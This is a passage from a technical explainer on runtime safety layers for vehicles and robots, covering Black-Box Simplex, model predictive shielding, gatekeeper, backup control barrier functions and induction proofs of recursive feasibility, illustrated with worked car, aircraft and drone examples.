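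*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, a short account of the same architecture by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, gives two reasons to keep the two controllers separate even when neither needs a proof. A controller that only has to find a way to safety is easier to design than one that must also complete the mission, and separate controllers let engineers use existing products for either job.

### When the layer never interferes

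By Mehmood and colleagues' transparency theorem, the primary controller's own action reaches the machine in every cycle if three conditions hold:

- Every action the primary controller proposes is recoverable.
- Whenever a permanently safe sequence beginning with that action exists, the backup controller finds one.
- The monitor accepts every permanently safe sequence.

Real systems will rarely meet the last two conditions exactly. Finding a plan whenever one exists is a hard search problem, and the numerical optimiser that Mehmood and colleagues used for their robots does not guarantee success. A monitor that overestimates the effect of disturbances will also reject some good plans. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict how often a real layer will interfere. It is more useful for diagnosis. If the layer overrides a recoverable action, either the backup controller failed to find a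 plan or the monitor rejected a good one.

### Twelve robots crossing a circle

In the first case study, simulated robots started at rest around a circle of radius 10 and had to swap sides without coming within 1.7 of each other (the simulation has no units). Both controllers used *model-predictive control*, which repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions by solving an optimisation problem. The primary controller was designed to steer the robots to their targets, and the backup controller to steer them all out of the circle. To provoke errors, Mehmood and colleagues limited the number of steps the optimiser could take.

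With seven robots, the backup controller proposed paths that crossed at the eleventh step. The monitor rejected the plan, and the stored sequence brought all seven out safely. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten plans. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 to each other.

Each plan ended with zero acceleration, so the robots would coast in straight lines forever. The monitor accepted this ending if no two of those lines crossed ahead of the robots. That test is slightly too weak, because a robot can pass one unit behind another that is barely moving, which is closer than the limit of 1.7, without their lines crossing ahead of them. A sounder test is to check whether the distance between each pair is growing at the end of the plan. Two objects moving in straight lines at constant speed have only one closest approach, so once they start moving apart, they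 keep moving apart.

These runs assumed exact sensors and a perfect model. To allow for errors, the monitor has to replace the single simulated path with a *reachable set*, which contains every state the robots could be in at each step. Mehmood and colleagues represented this set as a *zonotope*, which is the set of all points reached by starting at a centre point and adding fixed vectors, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. The robots' equations are linear, so the monitor can move the set forward one step by multiplying the centre and the vectors by a matrix, then adding more vectors for each new disturbance.

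Seven robots together have 28 state variables. When the starting positions and velocities were uncertain by up to 0.1, describing the set took 112 vectors, and a laptop computed bounds for the whole plan in about 1.5 milliseconds. When a disturbance of up to 0.02 instead affected each variable in every step, the number of vectors grew to 364 over twelve steps, and the computation took about 2 milliseconds. Both computations were fast enough for the 300-millisecond control step.

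Permanent safety is harder to guarantee under such disturbances. A disturbance that always pushes a robot's velocity in the same direction acts like a steady acceleration, and a fixed list of actions never corrects for it. If it never stopped, it could eventually push two separating robots back together, so no fixed list would be permanently safe. Abate and colleagues avoid part of this problem by storing a sequence of control rules instead of fixed actions. Each rule sets the action based on the measured state, so it can correct for disturbances. The sequence must end in a region where the backup controller can keep the system despite further disturbances.

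### Up to fifteen F-16s on collision courses

In the second case study, simulated F-16s started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The primary controller sent each one straight across, so they would have collided in the middle. The backup controller used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The networks compress a table of hundreds of gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy, and give turn advice for a pair of aircraft. In larger groups, each aircraft ran the networks against every other aircraft and followed the advice for the closest one.

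Mehmood and colleagues compared this system running alone with the same networks running inside Black-Box Simplex, whose monitor accepted only plans that kept the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe. The layer let the aircraft come much closer together, which is an advantage because it changed their direct routes only as much as the 1,500-foot limit required. The limit is also easy to change, whereas changing it in the original system would have meant recomputing the table and retraining the networks. In a test with seven aircraft, the networks alone let aircraft come within 277 feet of each other, while the layer prevented collisions with the limit set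 to 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet.

The aircraft simulations had no disturbances, and the monitor followed one exact path per aircraft. The half-foot margin in the largest test is therefore weak evidence of safety in real flight, where a gust could immediately eliminate it. The chosen limit is still larger than 500 feet, the standard definition of a near collision. A reachable-set check like the one for the robots would be much harder, because the fifteen aircraft have 240 state variables and nonlinear equations. Mehmood and colleagues doubt that an existing tool for such systems could handle that many variables.

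Computing speed is a problem too. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that rate, in the two seconds between decisions, a single processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for all fifteen aircraft, which need nearly two minutes to cross the circle. The study shows that the logic works but doesn't show that it can run fast enough on board. Faster code or parallel processors could close this gap.

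### Choosing among several backup plans

Kim and colleagues point out a weakness in many of these layers. They block an action if the backup manoeuvre would fail, even when the primary controller would remain safe on its own. If the backup can only brake, the layer will stop a car 8 m from the wall even when the primary controller is about to steer round it. Checking several backup plans reduces such interventions, because the layer can accept an action if any one plan works.

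The simplest approach is to take backup plans from a fixed set of manoeuvres. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16's ground-collision system has one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up, and the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System has nine. Engineers can verify each manoeuvre before flight, checking them in flight takes little computing, and pilots know what the aircraft will do.

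Having even two backup controllers to choose from can let the safety layer intervene later. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used two backup controllers, one driving at 1 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s, for a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. In simulations with a deliberate steering fault, the robot strayed an average of 0.406 m before the layer intervened with only the slow controller available, and 0.392 m with only the fast one. With both available, it strayed 0.439 m, about 8% farther than with the slow controller alone.

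An optimiser can fit the backup plan to the situation, as in the robot study, but it needs more time and may not find a plan. But the backup plan doesn't have to be optimal. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) shows how to optimise the backup plan as well, though it describes its filter as particularly useful where workable plans are easy to generate, even if they aren't optimal.

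Sampling is a third option. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that simulates the proposed action and then tries many random action sequences from the resulting state. If at least one is safe, the filter accepts the action and stores the best sequence. If none is, it uses the stored sequence from the previous cycle. In the paper's single-robot test, the filter drew only sequences that end in a complete stop. If the model is right, failing to sample a safe sequence can therefore cause an unnecessary intervention but not a crash.

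Park and colleagues also bound how needless an intervention can be. Let ε be the largest acceptable chance that a fresh random sequence would have been safe after all, and β the acceptable risk that the bound fails. The number of samples N must then satisfy

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 757 samples. If one sequence in ten were safe, 757 independent draws would almost certainly include a safe one. The chance that N draws all miss a safe sequence is 0.9ᴺ, which is already below 10⁻¹⁶ at N = 350, so the formula is conservative.

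The bound depends on how the filter draws its samples. If a robot could escape to the right but nearly all samples go left, the filter will intervene needlessly and still satisfy the bound. Park and colleagues acknowledge this. In their experiment, they placed a robot at every point of a fine grid around several obstacles and counted the positions where the filter intervened. With 757 samples, a sampling method that concentrates on one direction led to 5,730 interventions. A method that pushes the samples apart, so that they cover several ways around an obstacle, led to 4,672, or 18% fewer. Increasing the number of samples twentyfold, from 379 to 7,569, reduced interventions by less than 4% with either method.

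They also tested the filter at a simulated road junction, where a learned controller steered up to five cars. In 100 test cases with five cars, the controller alone caused 15 collisions. The filter prevented all of them but intervened in 38 cases, at least 23 of which would have ended without a collision anyway.

### Fail-safe trajectories for road vehicles

Planners for automated cars can build the same check into every trajectory they compute. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a trajectory with two parts. The first is the motion the car intends to follow until the next planning step, and the second is a fail-safe manoeuvre that leads from there to a safe state. If the combined trajectory fails verification, the planner modifies the intended part and tries again. If no version passes, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre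 it verified in the previous step.

Designers have to decide how hard this manoeuvre should brake. Gentle braking is more comfortable for passengers, but the car will have to use the manoeuvre more often, as with the half-strength brakes in the earlier example.

Other road users make the constraint set uncertain, especially those the car can't see. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, cite a crash in San Francisco in February 2024, when a driverless Waymo car hit a cyclist whom a delivery truck had hidden from view. Their planner computes a reachable set of every position and speed that an unseen vehicle could have. As the car sees more of the road, the planner removes the possibilities that the new view rules out. The planner's optimistic plan assumes that visible traffic behaves as predicted and that no hidden traffic emerges. The car may follow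 this plan only while it has a fallback that avoids the entire reachable set.

The main planner should take this fallback into account. Suppose the car approaches a blind crossing at 4 m/s, and its fallback is to stop before the crossing. If the planner ignores the fallback, the car holds its speed until 8 m from the crossing, where the layer brakes fully if the view is still blocked. The planner can instead slow the car to 2 m/s before that point. The car then needs only 2 m to stop, so it can get much closer before it has to brake, and from there it may be able to see round the obstacle. Nyberg and colleagues argue that without such planning, a filter may still prevent the collision, but only by intervening in an uncomfortable or inefficient way.

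The guarantee depends on assumptions about how people behave. Nyberg and colleagues assume that hidden road users obey the traffic rules and that the car perfectly perceives everything in its line of sight, and they tested the planner only in simulation. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives controlled braking as an example of a fallback that keeps the car in its terminal set. Braking does this only if human drivers do nothing too irrational or hostile after the planned period ends. No terminal set on a public road is safe by physics alone, because somebody can always drive into a stationary car.

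### Verifying the backup in advance or checking every plan

Jäger and colleagues argue for doing the proof in advance, because a check that involves heavy computation may not finish within a control cycle, particularly on a small on-board computer. They verified each backup controller on a laptop, which took about 100 minutes, and stored the results as tables. Each decision on the robot then took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a 50-millisecond cycle.

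In Black-Box Simplex, a late check does not make the machine unsafe, because the monitor can abandon the check and use the stored sequence, but the machine may then stop or turn away unnecessarily. Advance verification is hard to apply to large systems because the tables grow quickly with the size of the system. Jäger and colleagues had to cover only two state variables (the robot's distance from the path and its heading) and the path's curvature, whereas nobody could build such a table for the 240 variables of the fifteen aircraft.

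Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, object to checking by simulation for a different reason. The check gives only a yes or no, so the engineer can't learn from it how quickly the machine would recover or how much disturbance the plan could absorb. They instead certify a recovery controller in advance, along with a tube of states around a reference path. From anywhere in the tube, the controller reduces the distance to the path exponentially, so the effects of small disturbances die away. While the machine runs, the monitor only has to compute the machine's distance from the path. The method repeatedly brought a full-scale racing car back from the limits of its tyres' grip in the rain.

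Another objection is that the layer must calculate at every step how the backup path would change with the machine's current state. This applies to filters that adjust actions with a quadratic program, but not to Black-Box Simplex, which only accepts or rejects a plan. The lack of a safety margin is a fair criticism of both, because a plan that keeps two aircraft 1,500.5 feet apart passes the same test as one that keeps them a mile apart.

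Neither approach protects against a wrong model. Jäger and colleagues' proofs left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A monitor that looked one step ahead had been enough in the idealised simulation, but it let the real robot stray up to 11.4 m from a path it was supposed to keep within 1 m of. With a ten-step look-ahead, each backup controller on its own kept the robot within the limit in all 86 interventions, but the two together failed in 3 out of 43. Only a fifteen-step look-ahead (0.75 seconds) worked in every configuration. A monitor that simulated each plan with the same model would have made the same errors.

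## Finding the latest moment at which to intervene

Checking one proposed action shows only whether that action is safe. To interfere as little as possible, a runtime assurance layer can also calculate how long the primary controller could continue before the backup controller must take over.

The layer simulates the primary controller for T_S seconds, the *switching time*, and the backup controller after that. As before, the plan is *valid* if it stays within the constraint set and ends in the terminal set. The latest safe moment to intervene is the longest switching time for which the plan is still valid. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar measure for the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, called "time available", which is zero when a recovery started now would just scrape the ground.

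### The latest moment for the car

Hobbs and colleagues simulate a car that starts at rest 1.75 m from the wall, with a primary controller that always demands full acceleration. After t seconds the car moves at t metres per second and has covered t²/2 metres. It needs another t²/2 metres to stop, so braking after t seconds is early enough if

t²/2 ≤ 1.75 − t²/2, or t ≤ √1.75 ≈ 1.32 s.

A layer that runs ten times a second cannot switch at exactly 1.32 s. At 1.3 s, it predicts the result of accelerating for another 0.1 s. The car would then be 0.77 m from the wall but would need 0.98 m to stop, so the layer switches immediately. If the backup controller keeps control from then on, the car stops 0.06 m short of the wall.

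If the layer checked only every half second, it would have to switch at 1.0 s, and the car would stop 0.75 m short. Infrequent checks make the layer intervene earlier but don't make it unsafe, as long as each check covers the whole interval until the next one. A monitor that tests only the present state can be unsafe, because the car could cross the edge of the safe set between two checks. *CIPS* (2026) calculates the longest delay between checks at which this cannot happen.

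### Testing one switching time or many

*Model predictive shielding* tests a single switching time, the length of one control cycle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) proposed it for robot controllers that learn in a simulator. Each cycle has three steps.

1. The layer simulates the primary controller for one cycle, followed by the backup controller.
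2. If this plan is valid, the primary controller acts for one cycle.
3. If not, the backup controller acts.

An algorithm called *gatekeeper*, from the University of Michigan, tests many switching times up to a chosen horizon.

1. The layer simulates the primary controller for the whole horizon, followed by the backup controller.
2. If the plan is invalid, the layer shortens the primary controller's part by one time step and tries again.
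3. It stores the first valid plan it finds, which is the one with the longest switching time.
4. The primary controller acts until the stored switching time runs out or a new search replaces the plan.
5. If a new search finds no valid plan, the layer keeps following the old one.

In the example with the wall, both methods switch at the same moment. If it is too late to brake after another tenth of a second of acceleration, it is also too late after two tenths, so a longer search finds no later chance to brake. The methods differ only when a backup manoeuvre would fail if started now but work if started later.

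### A crossing where the car must not stop

Suppose the car is travelling at a steady 2 m/s and needs 2 m to stop. A level crossing begins 3 m ahead and ends 8 m ahead. The car may drive over the crossing but must not stop on it.

If the car brakes after T_S seconds, it stops 2T_S + 2 metres from its starting point. The plan is therefore valid if T_S is at most 0.5 s, because the car stops before the crossing, or at least 3 s, because it stops beyond it. If the car brakes at any time in between, it stops on the crossing.

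Model predictive shielding lets the car drive for half a second, in which it covers 1 m. If the car drove for another tenth of a second before braking, it would stop at 3.2 m, so the layer brakes, and the car stops at the near edge of the crossing. It then stays there permanently, because accelerating for a tenth of a second and then braking would leave it on the crossing.

With a horizon of 3 s or more, gatekeeper immediately finds a plan that stops the car beyond the crossing, so the car drives across. A horizon of 2.5 s would be just enough, because the layer could still find the same plan at the 1 m mark. With a horizon of 1 s, the longest plan available at the 1 m mark would stop the car at 5 m, in the middle of the crossing, so the layer stops the car before the crossing, as model predictive shielding does.

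If the car drives across, braking immediately between 1 m and 6 m would leave it on the crossing, so for 2.5 s the layer cannot safely intervene at once. If a new search fails during this time, the layer must continue with the stored plan instead of braking.

The layer also needs advance information about what the primary controller will do over the next few seconds, whereas model predictive shielding needs only the action proposed for the present cycle. A planner that outputs a whole trajectory provides this information, but a human driver does not. If the primary controller fails while the car is halfway across, something else has to drive the car off the crossing. The layer can do this by following the planned trajectory, provided it has stored that trajectory and not just the switching time.

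### Why model predictive shielding is a special case

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the primary controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, if both use the same backup controller and model. If model predictive shielding accepts a state, the plan with a switching time of one cycle is valid. Gatekeeper tests that switching time too, so its longest valid switching time is at least one cycle, and it also lets the primary controller act. When the horizon is exactly one cycle, the two methods are identical.

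The car at the 1 m mark shows that gatekeeper can accept more states. However, the theorem compares the methods one state at a time, so it doesn't show that gatekeeper intervenes less over a whole journey. Once the methods' decisions differ, the machines they control will be in different places and may meet different hazards.

The longer search can also make up for a weak backup controller. Suppose the car approaches the wall at 4 m/s, its backup controller brakes at half strength, and its primary controller would start braking fully 10 m from the wall. Model predictive shielding has to take over at 16 m, as in the earlier example. From the same point, gatekeeper can simulate the primary controller for 3.5 s, which covers 1.5 s at a steady speed and 2 s of full braking. The simulated car is then 4 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, so half-strength braking can just stop it in time. Gatekeeper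 therefore doesn't intervene if its horizon is at least 3.5 s.

The search can still miss valid plans if its time steps are too coarse. If the only safe place to stop were a half-metre gap between two crossings, the valid switching times at 2 m/s would span a quarter of a second. A search in half-second steps could skip them all.

### Backup control barrier functions

A *backup control barrier function* combines the simulated backup manoeuvre with the quadratic program described earlier. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) contains a step-by-step tutorial.

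In each cycle, the filter simulates the backup controller from the current state. It records the smallest safety margin along the path and the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal set. The smaller of the two serves as the barrier function, so the designer doesn't have to derive or store one.

The filter must also calculate how the next action would shift the simulated path. For example, if the car speeds up slightly, every later point on its braking path moves closer to the wall. Hobbs and colleagues show how to calculate these shifts by integrating a matrix of sensitivities along with the path, which requires a smooth backup controller. The filter then imposes the barrier condition at a finite number of points on the path, and the quadratic program finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so the backup controller never drives the machine.

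For the car, the smallest margin on the path is the gap that remains after full braking. Applying the barrier condition to this gap gives the same limit on acceleration as the stored function h, so a simulated path can replace the formula for the safe set. The size of this set depends on the backup controller. Chen and colleagues compared such sets with ones from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and sum-of-squares optimisation, and found that a good backup controller gives nearly the largest possible set in many practical problems.

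The filter acts earlier than gatekeeper. When the car accelerates from rest 1.75 m from the wall, a filter with α = 1 begins to limit the acceleration after about 0.66 s, while gatekeeper does not intervene until 1.3 s.

Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. If the barrier filter changes nothing in a given state and in all nearby states of its safe set, the primary controller can act without correction for at least a short time, and the machine will still be in the safe set. By the definition of that set, the backup manoeuvre works from there. So there is a valid plan with a positive switching time, and gatekeeper also lets the primary controller act.

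The condition about nearby states is necessary. A car might be exactly on the edge of its safe set, with a primary controller that brakes fully at that instant and eases off immediately afterwards. The barrier filter would have nothing to correct at that instant, but gatekeeper could not find any length of time for which the primary controller may safely continue. The proof also allows arbitrarily short switching times, so a real search in steps of a tenth of a second might intervene in a few states near the edge that the barrier filter would leave alone.

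### Simulated comparisons

Kim and colleagues compared the three methods in simulation. In the first test, a vehicle had to avoid a disc-shaped obstacle. Its primary controller steered to a line on one side of the disc, and its backup controller steered to a line on the other. From many starting points, switching to the backup immediately would have driven the vehicle into the disc, but switching after it had passed the disc was safe. Only gatekeeper accepted those starting points.

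In the second test, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel down a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, and the robot could avoid it only in a pocket in the side wall. The backup controller drove the robot to the pocket and kept it there. Under model predictive shielding and the barrier filter, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. Under gatekeeper, the robot hid in the pocket while the obstacle passed once. It left when switching to the backup at a later time became valid, and it reached the goal.

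The third test was on a simulated motorway. The primary controller kept the car at 10 m/s in a clear lane. The backup controller steered for an empty lane farther over, and there was a moving vehicle in the lane between. Model predictive shielding and the barrier filter both triggered unnecessary lane changes.

The results for the hallway and the motorway are averages over five runs with random starting conditions.

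| Test | Method | Time under primary control | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms |
| Motorway | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | yes | 27.90 ms |
| Motorway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.64 ms |
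| Motorway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.63 ms |

Searching more switching times need not take longer, because the simulations are independent and the layer can run them all at the same time. Running them in parallel cut gatekeeper's average computation time in the hallway to 1.30 ms, about the same as for model predictive shielding.

The tests show how large the difference can be, but not how large it usually is, because the scenarios are ones in which switching later helps. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the comparison, also helped to develop gatekeeper. On the motorway, a backup controller that simply braked in the clear lane would probably have passed the one-cycle test as well. In the hallway, gatekeeper searched 10 s ahead and then simulated 12 s of the backup manoeuvre, so it had to predict the obstacle's motion up to 22 s in advance. That is possible for an obstacle moving at a constant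 speed, but much harder for a person walking down a corridor.

### Choosing the cheapest switch instead of the latest

Switching before the latest safe moment is sometimes better. For example, if a drone's last safe exit from its route leads to a long detour, it may do better to leave the route earlier. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* therefore lets the designer choose a quantity to minimize, such as the distance from the intended path added up over time. The layer then picks the valid switching time that minimizes that quantity.

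The cost is zero while the machine follows the primary controller's plan, so only the backup part adds to the total. Since no plan can cost less than zero, a chosen plan that costs 5 is at most 5 worse than the best possible plan. The layer can calculate this bound during operation without knowing the best plan. The bound can be loose, because when every safe plan requires a large detour, it is high even if the layer has found the best one.

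The paper tests the method on three simulated aircraft flying in formation among 24 zones they must avoid. The aircraft cannot stop, so their backup plan is to join the leader's path, which a planner has already made safe. With gatekeeper, no aircraft entered a zone, and computing all the flight paths took 3.61 s. A full trajectory optimiser took 302.65 s and a barrier filter took 9.49 s, and aircraft entered zones with both. According to the paper, the functions used in the barrier filter may not have been valid control barrier functions, so its failure is only weak evidence against filters that use valid ones. The simulation also ignored collisions between the aircraft.

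A layer can choose among several primary plans in the same way. In *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (2025), an optimiser generates several routes, and the layer tests several switching times on each. The layer then commits to the safe combination of route and switching time with the lowest objective value, or keeps the previous plan if no combination is safe.

### When a resource is running out

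Some limits depend on how much of a resource, such as battery charge, the machine has already used. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) extends gatekeeper to resources that the machine can renew in certain places. A plan is valid only if it also stays within the budget and ends in one of those places. The latest safe moment is then the last one at which the machine can still get back to such a place in time.

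In one simulation, a drone flew at 10 m/s without satellite navigation. Its position error grew by 3 cm for every metre it flew and returned to zero at visual landmarks. The drone also had to keep at least eight recognisable features in its camera's view, and it learned their locations only as it flew. Since it couldn't hover, each backup plan ended in a circle around a landmark, where the error no longer grew.

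With a permitted error of 9 m, the drone could fly 300 m between landmarks, or just under 150 m out if it had to return. It turned back towards the start several times, mapping more of the ground on the way, then reached a landmark in the middle of the field and went on to the goal. With a permitted error of 5 m, it could fly only 167 m between landmarks. It kept setting out and turning back and never reached the goal, though it never broke a limit.

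A better return route lets the drone go farther, because a shorter way back leaves more distance for the way out. Cherenson and colleagues' planner, ReRoot, grows a tree of routes outwards from each known landmark. The drone can follow the branches back to the landmark from any point on the tree, and the planner keeps rearranging the branches to reduce the error that builds up on the way.

### Giving control back

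Once the backup controller has taken over, the layer needs a rule for returning control. An *unlatched* design returns it as soon as the primary controller's action passes the check again. If the car starts from rest 1.75 m from the wall, this layer returns control once braking has slowed the car to 0.2 m/s. The primary controller then accelerates for a tenth of a second, which uses up five of the remaining six centimetres. Hobbs and colleagues warn that frequent switching can wear out actuators, interrupt on-board equipment and make passengers uncomfortable.

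In a latched design, the release condition can be a fixed time, a particular state of the machine or a decision by a human operator. The F-16's ground-collision system holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

Another option is *hysteresis*, which sets a stricter condition for returning control to the primary controller than for letting it keep control. Suppose the car is 8.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s and its primary controller commands full acceleration, as in the earlier example of chattering. The unlatched layer returned control at 2.4 m/s. If the layer instead waits until the car could safely accelerate for half a second, it brakes until the car slows to 0.2 m/s. The primary controller then gets one uninterrupted half-second of acceleration, after which the layer brakes the car to a stop 5 cm from the wall. The car switches controllers far less often, but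 the first braking period lasts 3.8 s instead of 1.6 s.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a less strict rule, under which the layer returns control when h, at its present rate of change, would stay non-negative for a chosen number of cycles. Another takeover within that time is unlikely but possible. A rule of thumb is acceptable because the monitor still checks every action after control returns, so a poor rule causes extra switching but no danger.

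Switching rapidly between controllers can also make a machine unstable, even if each is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires a minimum *dwell time* under the backup controller, so the machine can settle before the primary controller takes over again.

The layer can also blend the two controllers' commands instead of switching. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes a weighted average, and gives pacemakers as an example of a device sensitive to small changes in control. But an average of two safe commands is not always safe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands steers the vehicle into the tree.

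### What it costs to wait

Intervening later requires a harsher manoeuvre. At 4 m/s, a car that starts braking 16 m from the wall can stop with a deceleration of 0.5 m/s². From 12 m it needs about 0.67 m/s², and from 8 m it needs the full 1 m/s².

Switching at the last safe moment also leaves no margin for error. A delay of a tenth of a second carries the car 0.4 m too far, and slightly weak brakes have a similar effect. Designers can leave a margin by having the backup controller take over when the remaining switching time falls below, say, 0.3 s. If the margin is too large, the layer will intervene needlessly. The developers of the F-16's system relied partly on pilots to judge when an intervention came too early.

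A reserve of this kind works for the wall, where switching earlier is always safe, but it can fail at the crossing. With a 3 s horizon, the only plan that clears the crossing stops the car at the crossing's far edge. Switching 0.3 s early would stop the car at 7.4 m, on the crossing. The layer therefore has to check that slightly earlier and later switches are also valid. A 4 s horizon makes this easier because it includes a plan that stops at 10 m and remains valid if the switch happens up to a second early.

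According to Hobbs and colleagues, a popular approach when a safety layer has several backup manoeuvres is to start the last available one just before it becomes too late. For instance, a car that could brake or swerve could continue past the last point at which braking would work, because it could still swerve. But if the steering then failed, the car could no longer stop in time.

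## Proving safety for unlimited time

A monitor can simulate only a few seconds ahead, but many runtime assurance designs guarantee safety for as long as the machine runs. The proof first shows that any plan passing a finite check is safe forever, then that the machine always has such a plan.

### The induction

If the car's braking plan brings it to a standstill after four seconds, the monitor doesn't have to simulate beyond that point, because the car is then in a terminal set. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* proves that the same holds for any plan that stays within the constraint set until it reaches a terminal set.

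The rest is a proof by induction that, in every control cycle, the monitor has a stored plan that is safe forever from the machine's present state. The proof shows that this is true in the first cycle, and that if it is true in one cycle, it is also true in the next.

1. At the start, the machine has such a plan. For a parked car, the plan can be to stay parked.
2. If the monitor accepts a new plan, that plan has passed the check. The machine carries out its first action, and the rest of the plan is safe forever from the state the machine reaches.
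3. If the monitor rejects the new plan, the machine carries out the next action of the stored one. The rest of the stored plan is still safe forever.
4. In both cases the statement is true again in the next cycle, and therefore in every cycle.

The primary controller can influence only whether the monitor accepts or rejects. The proof therefore holds whether that controller is a neural network, a careless driver or even a program designed to crash the car. Mehmood et al., Park et al. and Cherenson et al. all use this kind of induction to prove their methods safe. Control engineers call the underlying property *recursive feasibility*. According to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), planning filters have this property if the terminal set is invariant.

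Designs differ in what they do after a rejection. Park and colleagues drop the action just used and add one at the end that keeps the machine in the terminal set, so the stored plan always has the same length. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that uses an optimiser to plan N steps ahead. If the optimiser finds no plan, it tries for one of N − 1 steps, then N − 2 in the next cycle, and so on. Each shorter problem has a solution, because the remainder of the last plan is one. After N failures in a row, the machine is in the terminal set, and a controller designed for that set takes over. The shorter plans can still stay as close as possible to the primary controller's commands. But an optimiser can miss a solution that exists, so keeping the old plan in memory as well is safer.

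### Why a plan for two seconds is not enough

Each plan consists of the proposed action for 0.1 s, then full braking for 1.9 s. Suppose the monitor accepts any plan that keeps the car short of the wall for those two seconds, even if the car is still moving at the end.

The car approaches the wall at a steady 4 m/s. At 6.5 m from the wall, the monitor predicts that the car will travel 6.2 m in two seconds, and accepts the plan. At 6.1 m, it rejects the next plan, and the car starts to brake, following the stored plan. When that plan runs out, the car is 0.3 m from the wall and still moving at 2.1 m/s. It hits the wall at 1.95 m/s.

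The monitor applied its test correctly. With 6.1 m left, the car still had a plan that was safe for two seconds, because it would travel only 6 m in that time under full braking. A tenth of a second later it had 5.7 m left, but would travel 5.8 m in the next two seconds even under full braking. A safe two-second plan in one cycle therefore does not guarantee one in the next, so the induction fails. A plan that ends at a standstill doesn't have this problem, because the monitor can always extend it by another tenth of a second of standing still.

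For a car, looking further ahead can also solve the problem. Park and colleagues note that a plan based on braking must last longer than the vehicle takes to stop. At 4 m/s, a plan with more than four seconds of full braking always ends at a standstill, so it meets the terminal condition even if that condition isn't explicitly imposed. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so a longer simulation still leaves open what happens after it ends.

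### What the proof assumes

Each part of the argument depends on something that has to be true of the real machine.

| Assumption | What it supports | How it could fail for a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A safe plan exists at the start | The first cycle of the induction | Someone switches the layer on at 4 m/s, 7 m from the wall |
| The model contains the real behaviour | The check of each new plan | The tyres slip, and the model leaves out slipping |
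| Disturbances stay within their bounds | The check, and staying in the terminal set | The road is steeper than the designers allowed for |
| The state estimate is correct, or its error has a known bound | Starting the simulation from the right state | A sensor overestimates the distance to the wall |
| The actuators deliver the planned action | Following the stored plan | The brakes are worn |
| An action goes out on time in every cycle | The step from one cycle to the next | The monitor's computer freezes |
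| The path is safe between the checked instants | Treating a list of points as a whole path | The vehicle clips a pillar between two points |
| The terminal set stays safe | Safety after the simulation ends | Another car reverses into the parked one |

The first assumption is easy to meet if the machine starts at rest, but a layer that takes over a moving aircraft has to find its first safe plan before it can guarantee safety.

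The timing assumption is only that the next stored action is sent on time. A new plan may arrive late or never, as in Black-Box Simplex.

Because safety is checked only at separate instants, the check needs a small margin for motion between them. A robot that moves at up to 4 m/s travels at most 0.4 m between checks a tenth of a second apart, so it is never more than 0.2 m from a checked point. If every checked point is at least 0.2 m from an obstacle, the robot cannot touch the obstacle between checks.

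The monitor must also allow for errors in the state estimate. If the true distance to the wall may be 0.3 m less than measured and the true speed 0.1 m/s higher, the monitor should test (v + 0.1)² ≤ 2(d − 0.3), so at a measured 4 m/s the car needs 8.7 m instead of 8 m. *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) simulated a small quadrotor flying around an obstacle. The quadrotor broke the safety limit when its controller treated the estimated state as the true one, but stayed safe when the controller allowed for the error. For flights with a real quadrotor, the paper assumed that the true state was within the estimator's 99.8% confidence interval. Even a perfectly calibrated 99.8% interval misses the true state about once in 500 estimates. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) adds an allowance for estimation error to layers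 that simulate a backup manoeuvre.

### A terminal set that stays safe

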